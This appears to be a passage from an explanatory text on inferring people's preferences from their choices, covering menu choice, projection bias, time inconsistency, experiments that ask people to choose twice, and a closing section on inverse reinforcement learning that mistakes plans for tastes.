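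Separating the diner's beliefs from her tastes requires something besides her choices among menus. Dekel and colleagues suggest using money. If her mood affects how she values food but not how she values a dollar, the dollar can serve as a common unit across moods, much as it did in Köszegi and Rabin's coin bets. *Conditional Preference for Flexibility* (Sadowski, 2009) lets the choice of menu depend on outside information and uses how that choice varies to separate beliefs from tastes.

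Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, use what the person orders when the evening comes. If she orders fish on half the evenings when both dishes are available, the fish mood has a probability of one half, and the original account is right. If she orders it on a quarter of them, the alternative account is right. Her orders alone give the probabilities but not the strengths, because a diner who slightly prefers fish and one who would be miserable without it both order fish. Her choice of menus gives the product of probability and strength, so dividing by the probability gives the strength.

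This works only if the two kinds of choice fit together, which Ahn and Sarver say requires two conditions. If someone prefers a menu with an item added, she must sometimes choose that item. And if she sometimes chooses an item for a reason other than breaking a tie, she must have preferred the menu that included it. A diner who pays for steak to be on the menu and never orders it breaks the first condition. She may value choice for its own sake, or she may have foreseen a mood that never occurs. A diner who orders steak half the time but would not have paid to have it available breaks the second, and has overlooked one of her later wants. The observer can learn how often an overlooked mood occurs but not how much it matters, because the diner never made an advance choice with that mood in mind.

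Ahn and Sarver acknowledge that once a want has surprised the diner, she will probably expect it next time, so her ranking of menus may change while the observer is still collecting data.

When the observer divides by the observed frequency, he assumes that she knew that frequency. Suppose she believes the alternative account, with a one-in-four chance of a very strong fish mood, but the mood comes half the time. The observer sees fish on half of the evenings, assigns her the original utilities, and so underestimates by half how much she cares about fish when she wants it. He could not detect this error from her choices, because she foresaw both moods and is wrong only about how often they occur.

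### Menus in the laboratory

Dean and McNeill (2014) tested these ideas in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, which shares its main title with Ahn and Sarver's paper. They had workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, add pairs of three-digit numbers. A low contract paid $0.20 for 20 correct sums, a high contract paid $0.40 for 50, and a flexible contract offered both targets. Participants worked once under each contract and then chose between contracts for a final session, with small side payments used to measure how strong their preferences were.

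Of 239 participants, 124 passed checks for careless answers. Of these, 35 per cent gave up money to have the flexible contract rather than either of the others, and 48 per cent did so for at least one version of the low target. Only 6 per cent preferred a contract with fewer options. When Dean and McNeill included everyone, the 35 per cent rose to 43 per cent, so the screening did not create the result.

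People who paid to add an option were more likely than others to use it. Among those who paid to add the 50-sum target to the low contract, 77 per cent did 50 sums under the flexible contract, compared with 42 per cent of the rest. Among those who paid to add the 20-sum target to the high contract, 37 per cent stopped at 20, compared with 9 per cent of the rest.

In a separate treatment, Dean and McNeill made some high targets uncertain. A high target could be 30 sums, 70 sums, or either with equal probability. In the last case, participants learned which it was only after choosing a contract. Of the 61 people who passed the checks, 41 per cent wanted flexibility when the target was random, compared with 23 per cent when it was 30 and 16 per cent when it was 70. This is good evidence that uncertainty makes people want more options, although these participants were uncertain about the job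 rather than their tastes.

It is harder to say whether changing tastes lay behind the demand for flexibility in the main treatment. Dean and McNeill think that participants were unsure how they would later weigh effort against money. They considered whether people were instead afraid of running out of time, but those who had worked too slowly to finish 50 sums were less likely to want flexibility. A bigger problem with treating the experiment as a test of foresight is that participants did the sums that Dean and McNeill compared with their contract choices *before* they made those choices. Someone who had just done 50 sums knew it when she paid to keep that target. Each person also worked under each contract only once before choosing, so the percentages describe groups and cannot show how one person's choices vary from day to day.

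Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, reversed the order of the choices and added a temptation. At New York University, 120 participants each wrote down a strange event from their lives. An assistant picked the most entertaining story, and the experimenter opened its envelope in front of everyone and looked surprised. Participants then did a dull task for about 45 minutes. They watched a four-digit number that changed every second. At five unpredictable moments they had to enter the latest number, and they earned $2 for each correct entry. Anyone who read the story during the task would lose the pay for one of the five entries.

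Before the task, participants ranked three menus: no access to the story, guaranteed access, and a free choice during the task. Whatever their ranking, they had at least a 50% chance of getting the free choice. Toussaert could therefore observe people facing a temptation they had asked to avoid, which is rarely possible outside a laboratory.

The most common ranking, given by 36 per cent of participants, put no access first, free choice second and certain access last. The salad eater who expects to resist has the same ranking. The share fell to 23 per cent when Toussaert counted a preference as strict only if the participant would give up a little money or spend extra time on the task for it. Only 2.5 per cent gave the ranking of someone who expects to give in. Another 34 per cent put free choice first, though many of them would not give up money or time for it.

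The most common ranking does not by itself prove that resisting takes effort. In the salad example, the joint menu is worth 7 because the effort of resisting the burger subtracts 3. It would also be worth 7 to someone who resists effortlessly but has a three-in-four chance of giving in, since 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7. To distinguish these two cases, Toussaert asked participants what they expected to do. She also paid them for correctly guessing the choice of someone else with the same ranking, because paying people to predict their own choices gives them a reason to make the prediction come true.

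Of the 43 people with the most common ranking, 42 guessed that a person with that ranking would not read the story. Only one of the 27 who then had the choice read it, compared with a quarter of the other participants. They expected to resist and almost all did, yet they had still wanted the story out of reach. An observer who recorded only their behaviour during the task would have seen no sign of the temptation. The temptation may also have made the task harder. Among all participants, 32 per cent of those with a free choice answered all five prompts correctly, compared with 52 per cent of those without access, though the gap was only marginally significant once Toussaert adjusted for participants' preferences.

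Predictions were less accurate in the sample as a whole. About three quarters of those with a free choice did what they had expected, but nearly half of the 16 who read the story had not expected to. Participants were predicting only the next hour, and they did so in the same room, after the experimenter had already made them curious.

### Do people know what they will want?

Most advance choices require people to predict what they will want after a longer gap and a bigger change in their state. People shop for dinner after lunch and buy coats in August. The main objection to inferring later wants from earlier choices is that people make these predictions badly and err in a consistent direction.

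George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin named the tendency in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003). They argue that people usually understand which way their tastes will change but underestimate how far. Someone in state s′ who predicts how much she will value x in state s arrives at

ũ(x, s | s′) = (1 − α) · u(x, s) + α · u(x, s′).

α runs from 0 to 1. At 0 she correctly predicts how she will feel, and at 1 she assumes she will always feel as she does now.

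Suppose the diner is in a fish mood when she books. She still knows that a steak mood is equally likely on the night, but her present mood colours her picture of it. With α at one half, she predicts that in a steak mood fish will be worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 and steak will be worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6. The bias changes the value she puts on each menu:

| α | Fish only | Steak only | Both | Extra she would pay to add steak to fish |
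|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 1/4 | 7 | 5.5 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| 1/2 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 0 |

In the bottom row, she ranks the menus exactly as someone with a fixed preference for fish would, even though her tastes still vary just as much. Her later orders would reveal the mistake, because she would often order a dish she had not thought worth paying for.

The middle row is a bigger problem for Ahn and Sarver's method. She pays something for steak and sometimes orders it, so both of their conditions hold. The observer sees that the steak mood comes half the time, divides 1.5 by one half, and concludes that steak is worth 3 more than fish when she is in that mood, but the true difference is 6. Adding later choices reveals when she failed to foresee a want entirely, but not when she only underestimated it.

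Whether this matters in practice depends on the size of α. In an early experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, how hungry people were when they ordered affected which snacks they chose for a week later. Michael Conlin, Ted O'Donoghue and Timothy Vogelsang later studied mail orders for cold-weather clothing and gear in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (2007). If a cold day only reminded customers that they needed a warmer coat, they should be no more likely than usual to return it, but if the cold made them overestimate how much they would want it, returns should rise. The researchers found that a drop of 30 degrees Fahrenheit on the day of the order raised the probability of a return by about 4 per cent. Fitting the formula to the data, they estimated that α was roughly between a third and a half.

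Weather also affects car purchases, where we might expect people to be more careful than with a coat they can easily return. Meghan Busse and colleagues (2015) examined more than 40 million vehicle purchases in *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases*. Unusually warm weather raised convertibles' share of sales, and snow raised the share of four-wheel-drive vehicles. One afternoon's weather should hardly affect the value of a car that the buyer will drive for years. Busse and colleagues considered several rational explanations, such as buyers bringing forward a planned purchase, but none fully accounted for the pattern. They could not attribute it to projection bias alone, because sunshine may draw a buyer's attention to the folding roof without changing her forecast of how much she will enjoy it.

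These studies are evidence against assuming that advance choices accurately reflect later wants, but such choices can still be informative. If the direction of the bias is known, an observer who knows the weather on the day of the order, or whether the shopper had eaten, can partly correct for it. Correcting a stated preference is much harder without a record of the circumstances.

### Choosing and experiencing

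So far, the test of a forecast has been what the person chooses or keeps when the time comes. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued that this may be the wrong test. In *Back to Bentham?* (1997), he, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin distinguished decision utility, the weight an option carries in a choice, from experienced utility, how good or bad the experience is while it lasts. All the menu models in this section estimate decision utility. Ahn and Sarver, for example, check a diner's bookings against her orders, without data on how much she enjoys the meal.

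*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman and three colleagues, 1993) shows how far choices made in advance can diverge from later wants. In one trial, 32 men each held a hand in painfully cold water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the other, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When they had to choose which trial to repeat, 22 chose the longer one. They were choosing in advance, but unfamiliarity can hardly explain their choice, since they had just been through both trials.

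Kahneman's explanation is that people choose by memory, which depends heavily on the worst moment and the end of an experience and very little on how long it lasted. On this view, most of the men made a mistake by choosing the same minute of pain plus another half minute of discomfort. One could reply that the memory lasts longer than the discomfort, so a person may sensibly prefer the trial that leaves the better memory. The choice is the same on either interpretation, so Kahneman and his colleagues could separate the two utilities only by having the men report their discomfort continuously while their hands were in the water.

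## When people abandon a plan, have they erred or have their needs changed?

Nora ordered fruit on Monday but took chocolate on Friday. To infer her preferences from the switch, an observer needs to know whether it was a lapse. Economists have studied this question since the 1950s, and for the past thirty years have also run experiments in which the same people choose twice.

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagines a man who divides a fixed stock of goods over the years ahead in the way that seems best to him today. Strotz concludes that the man, if free to reconsider the plan later, will generally disobey it even if his wants and means turn out just as he expected. Economists call this time inconsistency. The condition about wants and means is essential because someone whose wants change unexpectedly may have a good reason to drop a plan.

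Strotz traced the problem to how people discount the future. A man may look forward to drinking champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday or because it is soon. The birthday stays where it is as the year passes, but the date gets nearer. If nearness matters, two future dates can change in relative importance as they approach. They keep the same relative importance only if he discounts at a constant rate:

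λ(t) = kᵗ,

where λ(t) is the weight he gives to a pleasure t years away and k is a constant. In 1956 he then compares 1957 with 1958 exactly as he will in 1957, so he keeps to his plan.

Strotz supposed that most people are born giving too much weight to the near future. Someone who knows this about himself can bind himself in advance or consider only plans he will actually carry out. Strotz took his salary in twelve monthly payments rather than nine, although he could have used the interest he gave up. He thought people would bind themselves more often if they were sure of their future tastes and opportunities.

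### The pull of the present

Economists now usually describe this weakness with a formula called quasi-hyperbolic discounting:

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …).

Here u₀ is the utility a person gets now, u₁ is what she gets one period later, and so on. The factor δ discounts each further period at a constant rate, as Strotz's k does. The present-focus parameter β multiplies all later utility. If β is 1, she discounts at a constant rate and keeps to her plans. A β below 1 gives extra weight to the present, and a β above 1 gives extra weight to the future.

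Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, give an example that we can apply to Nora. Fruit gives her 25 units of utility when she eats it and 200 later, while chocolate gives her 100 at each time. With β at one half and δ at 1, she values them as follows:

| | In advance | At the moment of eating |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 0.5 × (25 + 200) = 112.5 | 25 + 0.5 × 200 = 125 |
| Chocolate | 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100 | 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150 |

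She orders fruit and then takes chocolate. This is a preference reversal, because her ranking of the snacks flips once they are immediately available. With these numbers, anyone whose β is below 0.75 would do the same.

But a person with a β of 1 could also make both choices. She would order fruit, because 225 is more than 200. If unexpected hunger then raised the immediate pleasure of chocolate from 100 to 130, she would take chocolate, because 230 is more than 225. Economists call this kind of unforeseen change a taste shock.

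Early evidence for present focus came from choices between rewards at different delays. Kirby and Herrnstein (1995), in *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, found that 34 of 36 people switched from a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one as both delays shrank. These choices show that delay matters, but such experiments don't require anyone to break a plan. Someone may take $50 today over $60 next week because her rent is due today, and she might have made the same choice a month ago, knowing when the rent would be due.

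### Asking people twice

An observer needs to know what someone's plan was to tell whether they abandoned it. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models*, point out that ordinary choice data don't include abandoned plans, because people never carry them out. Experimenters get around this by asking people to make a choice in advance, knowing it might be carried out, and then asking them to choose again later.

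Read and van Leeuwen asked 200 employees of banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam to choose a free snack for the following week, without mentioning an experiment. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were chocolate bars, crisps and coated nuts. A week later they came back and let everyone choose again. Some participants felt they ought to take what they had ordered, so the experimenters said they had no record of the orders and showed a list that contained only names.

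The experimenters also varied hunger. They took orders either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, and told people at which of these times the snack would come. This made four groups of 50.

| Hunger when ordering, then when eating | Ordered fruit | Of these, switched to an unhealthy snack |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry, then hungry | 22% | 82% |
| Full, then hungry | 44% | 82% |
| Hungry, then full | 56% | 69% |
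| Full, then full | 74% | 62% |

Overall, about half of the participants ordered fruit, but only about a fifth took it. In every group, at most 8 per cent of those who had ordered an unhealthy snack switched to fruit.

People who expected to be hungry when the snack came were over 30 percentage points less likely to order fruit, so they did plan for their later state. But being hungry when they ordered also made people about 20 points less likely to choose fruit, even though that hunger had no bearing on the following week, which is the projection bias discussed earlier.

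Projection bias can't easily explain the groups who ordered and ate at the same time of day. Those who were full both times could have predicted what they would want from what they wanted when ordering, yet the share choosing fruit fell from 74 per cent to about 30 per cent. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. The drop is the study's best evidence for a lapse, though hunger at the two times was matched only on average. Someone who had soup for lunch one week and a sandwich the next could be in the "full" group both times and still want different snacks.

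Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015), in *Working Over Time*, replaced snacks with tedious work. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, reanalysed the results for the 80 participants with complete and usable data. In the first week, participants divided tasks such as transcription between the second and third weeks, and in the second week they divided them again. The computer had a 10 per cent chance of carrying out the early decision and a 90 per cent chance of carrying out the later one, so participants had reason to take both seriously. On average, they planned to do roughly half the work in the second week, but once it arrived they assigned it only about 45 per cent.

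Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, used the method in people's homes. They recruited 389 customers of two grocery stores in low-income parts of Chicago and Los Angeles for what looked like an ordinary promotion. Customers received a budget and chose from 20 foods for free delivery a week later. The delivery person brought the order along with extra foods and offered up to four exchanges. Customers could have ordered any of the resulting baskets originally, so an exchange contradicted the earlier choice.

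When customers had no way to commit themselves, 46 per cent of them exchanged at least one item. The baskets they kept held fewer fruits and vegetables and more calories, mostly from fat. Sadoff and her colleagues fitted a model of what customers valued in food and found that customers gave fruits and vegetables less weight on the day than in advance.

### What could a consistent person do?

In all three experiments, people moved towards whatever was more pleasant at the time, and many economists would conclude that they were time-inconsistent. Strack and Taubinsky ask whether this follows. They imagine an observer with better data than any experiment could supply. He knows how a person ranks a set of options in advance, and exactly how often she has each possible ranking later, when she has learned her state, which might be her hunger, mood or workload. He never sees that state.

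By their definition, she is time-consistent if a single state-dependent utility function u(x, s) explains all of this. Her later ranking in each state s must follow u(x, s), and her advance ranking must follow the average of u(x, s) over the states, weighted by their true probabilities, as in the formula for Nora's Monday order. A consistent person may want different things at different times, as long as she allowed for this correctly when she planned. The definition excludes anyone who gets the probabilities wrong, such as an optimist who always expects next week to be quieter than it is.

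Strack and Taubinsky show that a population of such people could produce Read and van Leeuwen's overall result. Suppose each person has an 80 per cent chance of feeling normal on the day, in which case she prefers the unhealthy snack by 1 unit. She has a 20 per cent chance of feeling gorged, and then she prefers the healthy snack by 5 units. If she doesn't know which it will be, the unhealthy snack is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 relative to the healthy one, so she orders the healthy one. Now suppose that 38 per cent of people don't know their later state when they order, and the other 62 per cent do. In a population of 1,000, this gives:

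| | People | Order the healthy snack | Take the healthy snack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't know their later state | 380 | 380 | 76 |
| Know their later state | 620 | 124 | 124 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **504** | **200** |

The share choosing the healthy snack falls from 50 per cent to 20 per cent, and nobody has lapsed. The switching also goes only one way, because 304 people move to the unhealthy snack and none move to the healthy one. (The working paper puts the share who switch at 38 per cent, but this includes the 76 people who feel gorged and keep the healthy snack.)

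The example works because people who are unsure order the snack they would badly miss if they needed it. Most then find that they don't need it. Someone who packs an umbrella every morning and usually doesn't use it is doing the same thing, and we don't consider her weak-willed.

### When reversals refute consistency

Strack and Taubinsky's main theorem shows how much this kind of explanation can account for. It applies when the options lie along a line, such as the share of a job to do this week, and the person's later preferences are single-peaked, meaning that in every state she has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. A choice between two options always meets these conditions.

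Suppose the observer knows her complete advance ranking, and her later rankings contain no ties. Then her choices are inconsistent if and only if there are two options x and y such that

she ranks x at least as high as y in advance, but prefers y to x in every later state.

Only a reversal that happens with certainty refutes consistency. Someone who orders fruit and then prefers chocolate on 99 days out of 100 could be consistent, if on the remaining day she wants fruit more than 99 times as much as she usually wants chocolate. In the effort experiment, a participant who plans an equal split would have to move work in the same direction every time to refute consistency. If she sometimes sticks to the plan or moves work the other way, she could still be consistent.

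When the observer knows only part of the advance ranking, a contradiction can also involve several options. Suppose that in advance she prefers 4 hours of work to 2, and 1 hour to 3, but later she always prefers 2 hours to 1, and 3 hours to 4. She has not reversed any single preference, but the four preferences form a circle, so no utility function fits them all.

With two options, the proof is simple. If she prefers x in even one state, the observer can assume that her preference in that state is strong enough to outweigh her preferences in all the other states. With more options, changing one utility affects several comparisons, so Strack and Taubinsky use a geometric argument.

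They represent each utility function as a point, with one coordinate for each option. One set contains every utility function that fits the advance ranking, and a second contains every average utility function that the later rankings allow. The person is consistent if the two sets share a point. Both sets are convex, so if they share no point, a flat boundary separates them. The boundary assigns a weight to each option, and the weights add up to zero. The positive and negative weights can therefore be read as two lotteries. She must prefer one of them in advance and the other later.

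We still have to reduce the two lotteries to two single options. Take the option she ranks last in advance. If she later prefers it to some other option in every state, we have found a certain reversal. If not, single-peakedness lets us lower its average later utility without limit while leaving the other options' averages unchanged. We can also lower its advance utility without limit, because it is already last. A boundary that separates the two sets can't give weight to a coordinate that we can lower without limit in both, so this option must have zero weight. We drop it and repeat the argument with the remaining options until we find a certain reversal.

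This step can fail if the options don't lie along a line. Strack and Taubinsky construct a case with six options in which no preference between two options is certain to reverse. In advance, the person must prefer a random draw from three of the options to a random draw from the other three, but in every later state she must prefer the second draw. Her choices are then inconsistent, but an observer who only compared pairs would miss the inconsistency.

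The theorem weakens the evidence from the experiments. Strack and Taubinsky knew of no study that asks people twice and finds the kind of reversal the theorem requires, and they still describe such reversals as rare in the published version (Strack and Taubinsky, 2026). The theorem doesn't apply to Sadoff and colleagues' data, because foods don't lie along a line, but a separate result does. Sadoff and colleagues' statistical model gives every food some chance of being a customer's favourite on the day, and Strack and Taubinsky prove that consistent people can produce any data of that form.

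But a possible explanation may still be far-fetched. If a share q of those who order fruit later prefer chocolate, and they all had the same expectations when they ordered, a consistent explanation requires that

(average strength of preference among those who still want fruit) ÷ (average strength among those who now want chocolate) > q/(1 − q).

For Read and van Leeuwen's participants who were full both times, q was 62 per cent, so the ratio must be above 1.6, which is easy to believe. For those who were hungry both times, q was 82 per cent, so the ratio must be above 4.5. It is harder to believe that hungry office workers feel so strongly about apples, although only 11 people in that group had ordered fruit.

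The direction of the reversals is also evidence. In most studies they favour immediate gratification, which Strack and Taubinsky accept is probably no coincidence, though they think economists should still update cautiously on such results. *Advance Ordering for Healthier Eating?* describes the same pattern in a university study, where people ordered lunches with about 100 fewer calories (10 per cent) when they ordered ahead than when they ordered to eat immediately. But people also abandon plans when nothing is tempting them. In *Choice reversal without temptation*, Casari and Dragone (2015) asked people for their plans, followed them over several dates, and found widespread reversals and a demand for flexibility.

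### One set of choices, many values of beta

Many experimenters want to measure present focus as well as detect it. Strack and Taubinsky show how much such a measurement depends on what the experimenter assumes people know. Their example resembles the effort experiment. A person must divide one unit of work between two weeks, and doing a share x of it in a week costs θ · xᵞ. The exponent γ determines how quickly work becomes unpleasant, and θ, which varies from week to week, measures how inconvenient work is in that week. In advance, she minimises

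E[θ₁xᵞ + θ₂(1 − x)ᵞ].

Both weeks are still in the future, so β reduces both costs equally and has no effect on the plan. When the first week starts, she minimises

E[θ₁xᵞ + βθ₂(1 − x)ᵞ],

using whatever she has learned by then. Suppose she planned to do half the work in the first week, but when it comes, she chooses 45 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 12 points. The estimates of β below all fit these choices exactly.

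| What she learns, and when | β if γ = 2 | β if γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both weeks' inconvenience as the first week starts; the two are independent and equally variable | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| The first week's in advance; the second week's as the first week starts | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| The second week's in advance; the first week's as it starts | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| The first week's as it starts; a bad first week predicts a milder problem in the second | 0.56 | 0.15 |
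| The first week's as it starts; a bad first week predicts an even worse second | 1.53 | 8.17 |

The timing matters because, in this example, very inconvenient weeks are rare but terrible, so a typical week is easier than the average one. If only the second week was uncertain when she planned, she usually learns that it will be easier than the average she planned for, so it is sensible to postpone some work. Present focus then explains less of the postponement, and the estimate of β rises. If only the first week was uncertain, it usually turns out easier than she planned for, so she should do more work straight away. If she does less, she must be strongly focused on the present.

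Strack and Taubinsky derive each estimate in a supplement. The usual statistical method corresponds to the first row of the table, and its results are neither an upper nor a lower limit. We can dismiss a β of 8.17, which would mean that someone cares eight times as much about next week as about today, but this rules out only one assumption about what she knows. The remaining rows allow anything from severe present focus to a slight bias towards the future.

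Augenblick and colleagues estimated a separate β for each participant in the effort experiment. Strack and Taubinsky set aside the highest and lowest tenths of these estimates. If taste shocks can affect the cost of work in both weeks, the real data are also consistent with everyone sharing a single β anywhere from 0.66 to 1.12.

If taste shocks are small, as a defender of the experiments could argue, people who abandon one plan because of a low β should also abandon the next. Strack and Taubinsky could check this because Augenblick and colleagues repeated their procedure in weeks four to six. The correlation between participants' two estimates of β was −0.08, and even at the top of its margin of error, stable differences between people would explain only about 2 per cent of the variation in revisions. In Sadoff and colleagues' study, the corresponding figures were 4 to 11 per cent. Careless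 answers probably don't explain the effort results, because participants' early and revised allocations were strongly correlated, at 0.76 in the first round and 0.83 in the second.

These low correlations are good evidence that who revises a plan on a given day depends on something other than a stable personal weakness. People could still be present-focused, because if everyone had the same β of 0.8, it would produce no stable differences between them.

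### Pricing the change

The choices in these experiments show which option a person prefers but not how strongly. An observer can again use money as a common unit to compare her advance preference with her average later one. Strack and Taubinsky suggest using money that she will receive well after both choices, because her hunger on Friday should not affect what a dollar is worth to her next month.

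For small sums, a consistent person's prices must satisfy

price in advance = Σₛ p(s) · price in state s,

where p(s) is the probability of state s and the price is how much of the later money she would give up to have fruit rather than chocolate. A negative price means that she would pay for chocolate instead. Suppose she would pay $1 for fruit in advance. On the day, she would pay $1 for chocolate with a probability of 80 per cent and $5 for fruit with a probability of 20 per cent. Her average later price for fruit is 0.2 × $5 − 0.8 × $1 = $0.20. A consistent person would have offered 20 cents in advance, so she is inconsistent by this test, even though she still wants fruit on some days.

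Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, asked people how much unpleasant work they would do for various amounts of money, payable later. In this design, β is the pay a person asks for in advance divided by the average pay she asks for when the work is immediate. If she would agree on Monday to do an hour's work on Friday for $10, but on Friday asks for $12.50 on average, her β is 0.8. β doesn't depend on how much her Friday prices vary around that average or why.

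Instead of money, an experimenter could let people trade work next week against work in a year's time, because they are unlikely to learn anything in one week that changes how they expect to feel about work a year from now. Large sums of money can be a poor unit because someone who receives an unexpected bill between the two choices will value an extra $1,000 more than before, which would distort her prices.

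A gap in prices rules out the possibility that her needs varied and she had correctly allowed for this, but it doesn't show what kind of error she made. She may have a β below 1. She may have forecast her wants badly, which also violates consistency because the definition requires correct expectations. Or she may find resisting temptation unpleasant, as in Gul and Pesendorfer's model.

### Does a wish to be bound settle the matter?

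People who know they have a weakness may want protection from it, so an obvious remedy is to ask whether they want to give up the chance to revise. After the first delivery, Sadoff and colleagues asked their customers whether they wanted to keep the option of exchanging food or commit to their next order. Fifty-three per cent chose to commit, including 44 per cent of those who had exchanged something before and 60 per cent of those who hadn't.

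Sadoff and colleagues conclude that the people with the biggest self-control problems may be the least aware of them. But the figures would look the same if the customers who exchanged food were those whose needs varied most. Someone who never knows how many people will be at dinner has good reason both to exchange food and to refuse to commit.

Augenblick and colleagues found the opposite relationship. Participants who wanted to restrict their later choices had lower estimates of β, averaging 0.86 in the first round, compared with 0.96 for the others. This is some evidence that people differ in present focus, but it doesn't measure that focus. When Strack and Taubinsky allowed for taste shocks and again set aside the extreme tenths, the possible values of β ran from 0.44 to 1.11 for people who wanted the restriction and from 0.73 to 1.13 for those who didn't.

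The two ranges overlap so much because several kinds of people may ask for commitment. A present-focused person may refuse it because she values flexibility, as Strotz suggested, or because she doesn't foresee her own behaviour. A consistent person may accept it because she has misunderstood the offer. Someone with a β above 1 is time-inconsistent too, and may want to stop herself from putting off a pleasure. Theories that infer temptation from a person's choice of menus avoid part of this difficulty only by assuming that she foresees her later behaviour.

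### The pleasure of waiting

A person may also abandon a plan because having the plan was part of the pleasure. Cosaert and Potoms (2024), in *Intertemporal Consumption with Anticipating, Remembering, and Experiencing Selves*, cite a 1987 study in which George Loewenstein asked people when they would like a kiss from their favourite film star. They wanted to wait a couple of days so they could look forward to it.

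Suppose Nora has a good bottle of champagne. Drinking it is worth 10 to her, and each day of looking forward to it is worth 1, for up to five days. On Monday, opening it at once is worth 10 and opening it on Saturday is worth 15, so she plans to wait. By Saturday, she has already enjoyed those five days, so opening the bottle now is worth 10 and waiting until Thursday is worth 15. She puts it off, although nothing has surprised her.

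Cosaert and Potoms call this reverse time inconsistency, because she abandons her plan in order to wait longer. It also creates a puzzle that Loewenstein had noticed, because if Nora knows she will always put off opening the bottle, she has nothing to look forward to. Cosaert and Potoms solve this by assuming that the weight she gives to anticipation rises towards the end of the planning period, just enough to offset the shrinking wait, so she keeps to her plan.

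They tested the idea on a year of quarterly spending by Spanish households. A version of the model in which people get pleasure from anticipation and consumption, but not from memories, could explain the spending of about two thirds of the households. Adding memories let the model fit nearly all of them, but that version is so flexible that its good fit is only weak evidence for it. Among the households that fitted the narrower version, spending on restaurants, cinema and long-distance travel rose especially sharply towards the end of the year, as we would expect if people look forward to such things.

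Cosaert and Potoms conclude that time inconsistency isn't strictly needed to explain these households' behaviour. But their main test assumes that households foresee prices and income perfectly. The records also contain only what people bought, not what they had planned to buy, so nobody can tell which households abandoned a plan.

Anticipation could also mislead an observer who uses the money test. Suppose Nora would pay $2 for chocolate on the day, whatever her state, and another 50 cents for a week of looking forward to it. She would offer $2.50 in advance but only $2 on the day. The observer would conclude that she had become less keen on chocolate, although the extra 50 cents was for the week of anticipation, which she had enjoyed.

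## What happens when a learning algorithm mistakes a plan for a taste?

Economists can ask people to choose twice or to name a price, but a learning algorithm often has only a log of what people did. If the algorithm is wrong about how people plan, it can infer that they enjoy something they do for the sake of a later reward.

### Two students, one record

Suppose a student can study or rest tonight. Studying gives her a reward of −1 now and 10 tomorrow, when she sits an exam, while resting gives her nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the action value of studying is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, against 0 for resting, so she studies. A second student never thinks about tomorrow but enjoys studying, which gives him a reward of 8 tonight, so he studies too.

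Then the university cancels the exam. Studying is now worth −1 to the first student, so she rests. It is still worth 8 to the second, so he studies as usual.

Every far-sighted agent has a short-sighted double of this kind. The far-sighted agent picks the action with the highest action value, Q(s, a), which already includes everything the agent expects to follow. The double has an immediate reward of r′(s, a) = Q(s, a) and a discount factor of 0. Its action value is therefore also Q(s, a), so both agents rank the actions the same way in every state.

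Occasional mistakes don't give the double away. Many algorithms assume that people choose better actions more often, but not always, with

probability of a proportional to exp(c · Q(s, a)),

where c measures how reliably someone picks the best action. Researchers call this the Boltzmann-rational model. With c at one quarter, each student studies on 88 per cent of nights. An observer who knows c can work back from the 88 per cent to a difference of 8 between studying and resting, but not to whether the 8 comes from tonight's pleasure or tomorrow's exam.

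*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that economists who model planned choices arrive at the same formula but account for the randomness differently. They attribute the nights the student rests to taste shocks, which are things the observer can't see, such as a headache, that make resting her best choice. In machine learning, the randomness usually stands for error, which would make those nights mistakes, or for a bonus that the model gives to varied behaviour.

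An observer can also go wrong without assuming that she ignores the future altogether. If her discount factor is γ and the observer assumes g, her behaviour fits the reward function

r(s, a) + (γ − g) · E[V(s′)]

perfectly, because adding the discounted future, g · E[V(s′)], gives Q(s, a) again. The second term is a taste that she doesn't have. It grows with the error in the discount factor and with how much she has at stake later. If the observer knows that the exam is worth 10 and that the action value of studying is 8, the inferences are:

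| Discount factor the observer assumes | Inferred pleasure of studying | Prediction if there is no exam |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (correct) | −1 | Rests |
| 0.8 | 0 | Indifferent |
| 0.5 | 3 | Studies |
| 0 | 8 | Studies |

Mistaking a plan for a taste doesn't matter to someone who only wants to copy the student's behaviour while exams continue. But Rawat and Rust argue that preferences are worth inferring because they allow predictions about changes that have no close precedent. For example, Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, with little variation, so past sales give little direct evidence of what a lower tax would do. Economists therefore estimated what Danish car buyers want and simulated the lower tax. Lowering the tax is like cancelling the exam, and a model that has confused plans with tastes may wrongly predict how people respond to such a change.

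The largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Driving is a fairly safe case because a completed trip shows where the driver was going, so nobody is likely to conclude that commuters use the ring road because they enjoy it.

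### Ninety-nine dull days

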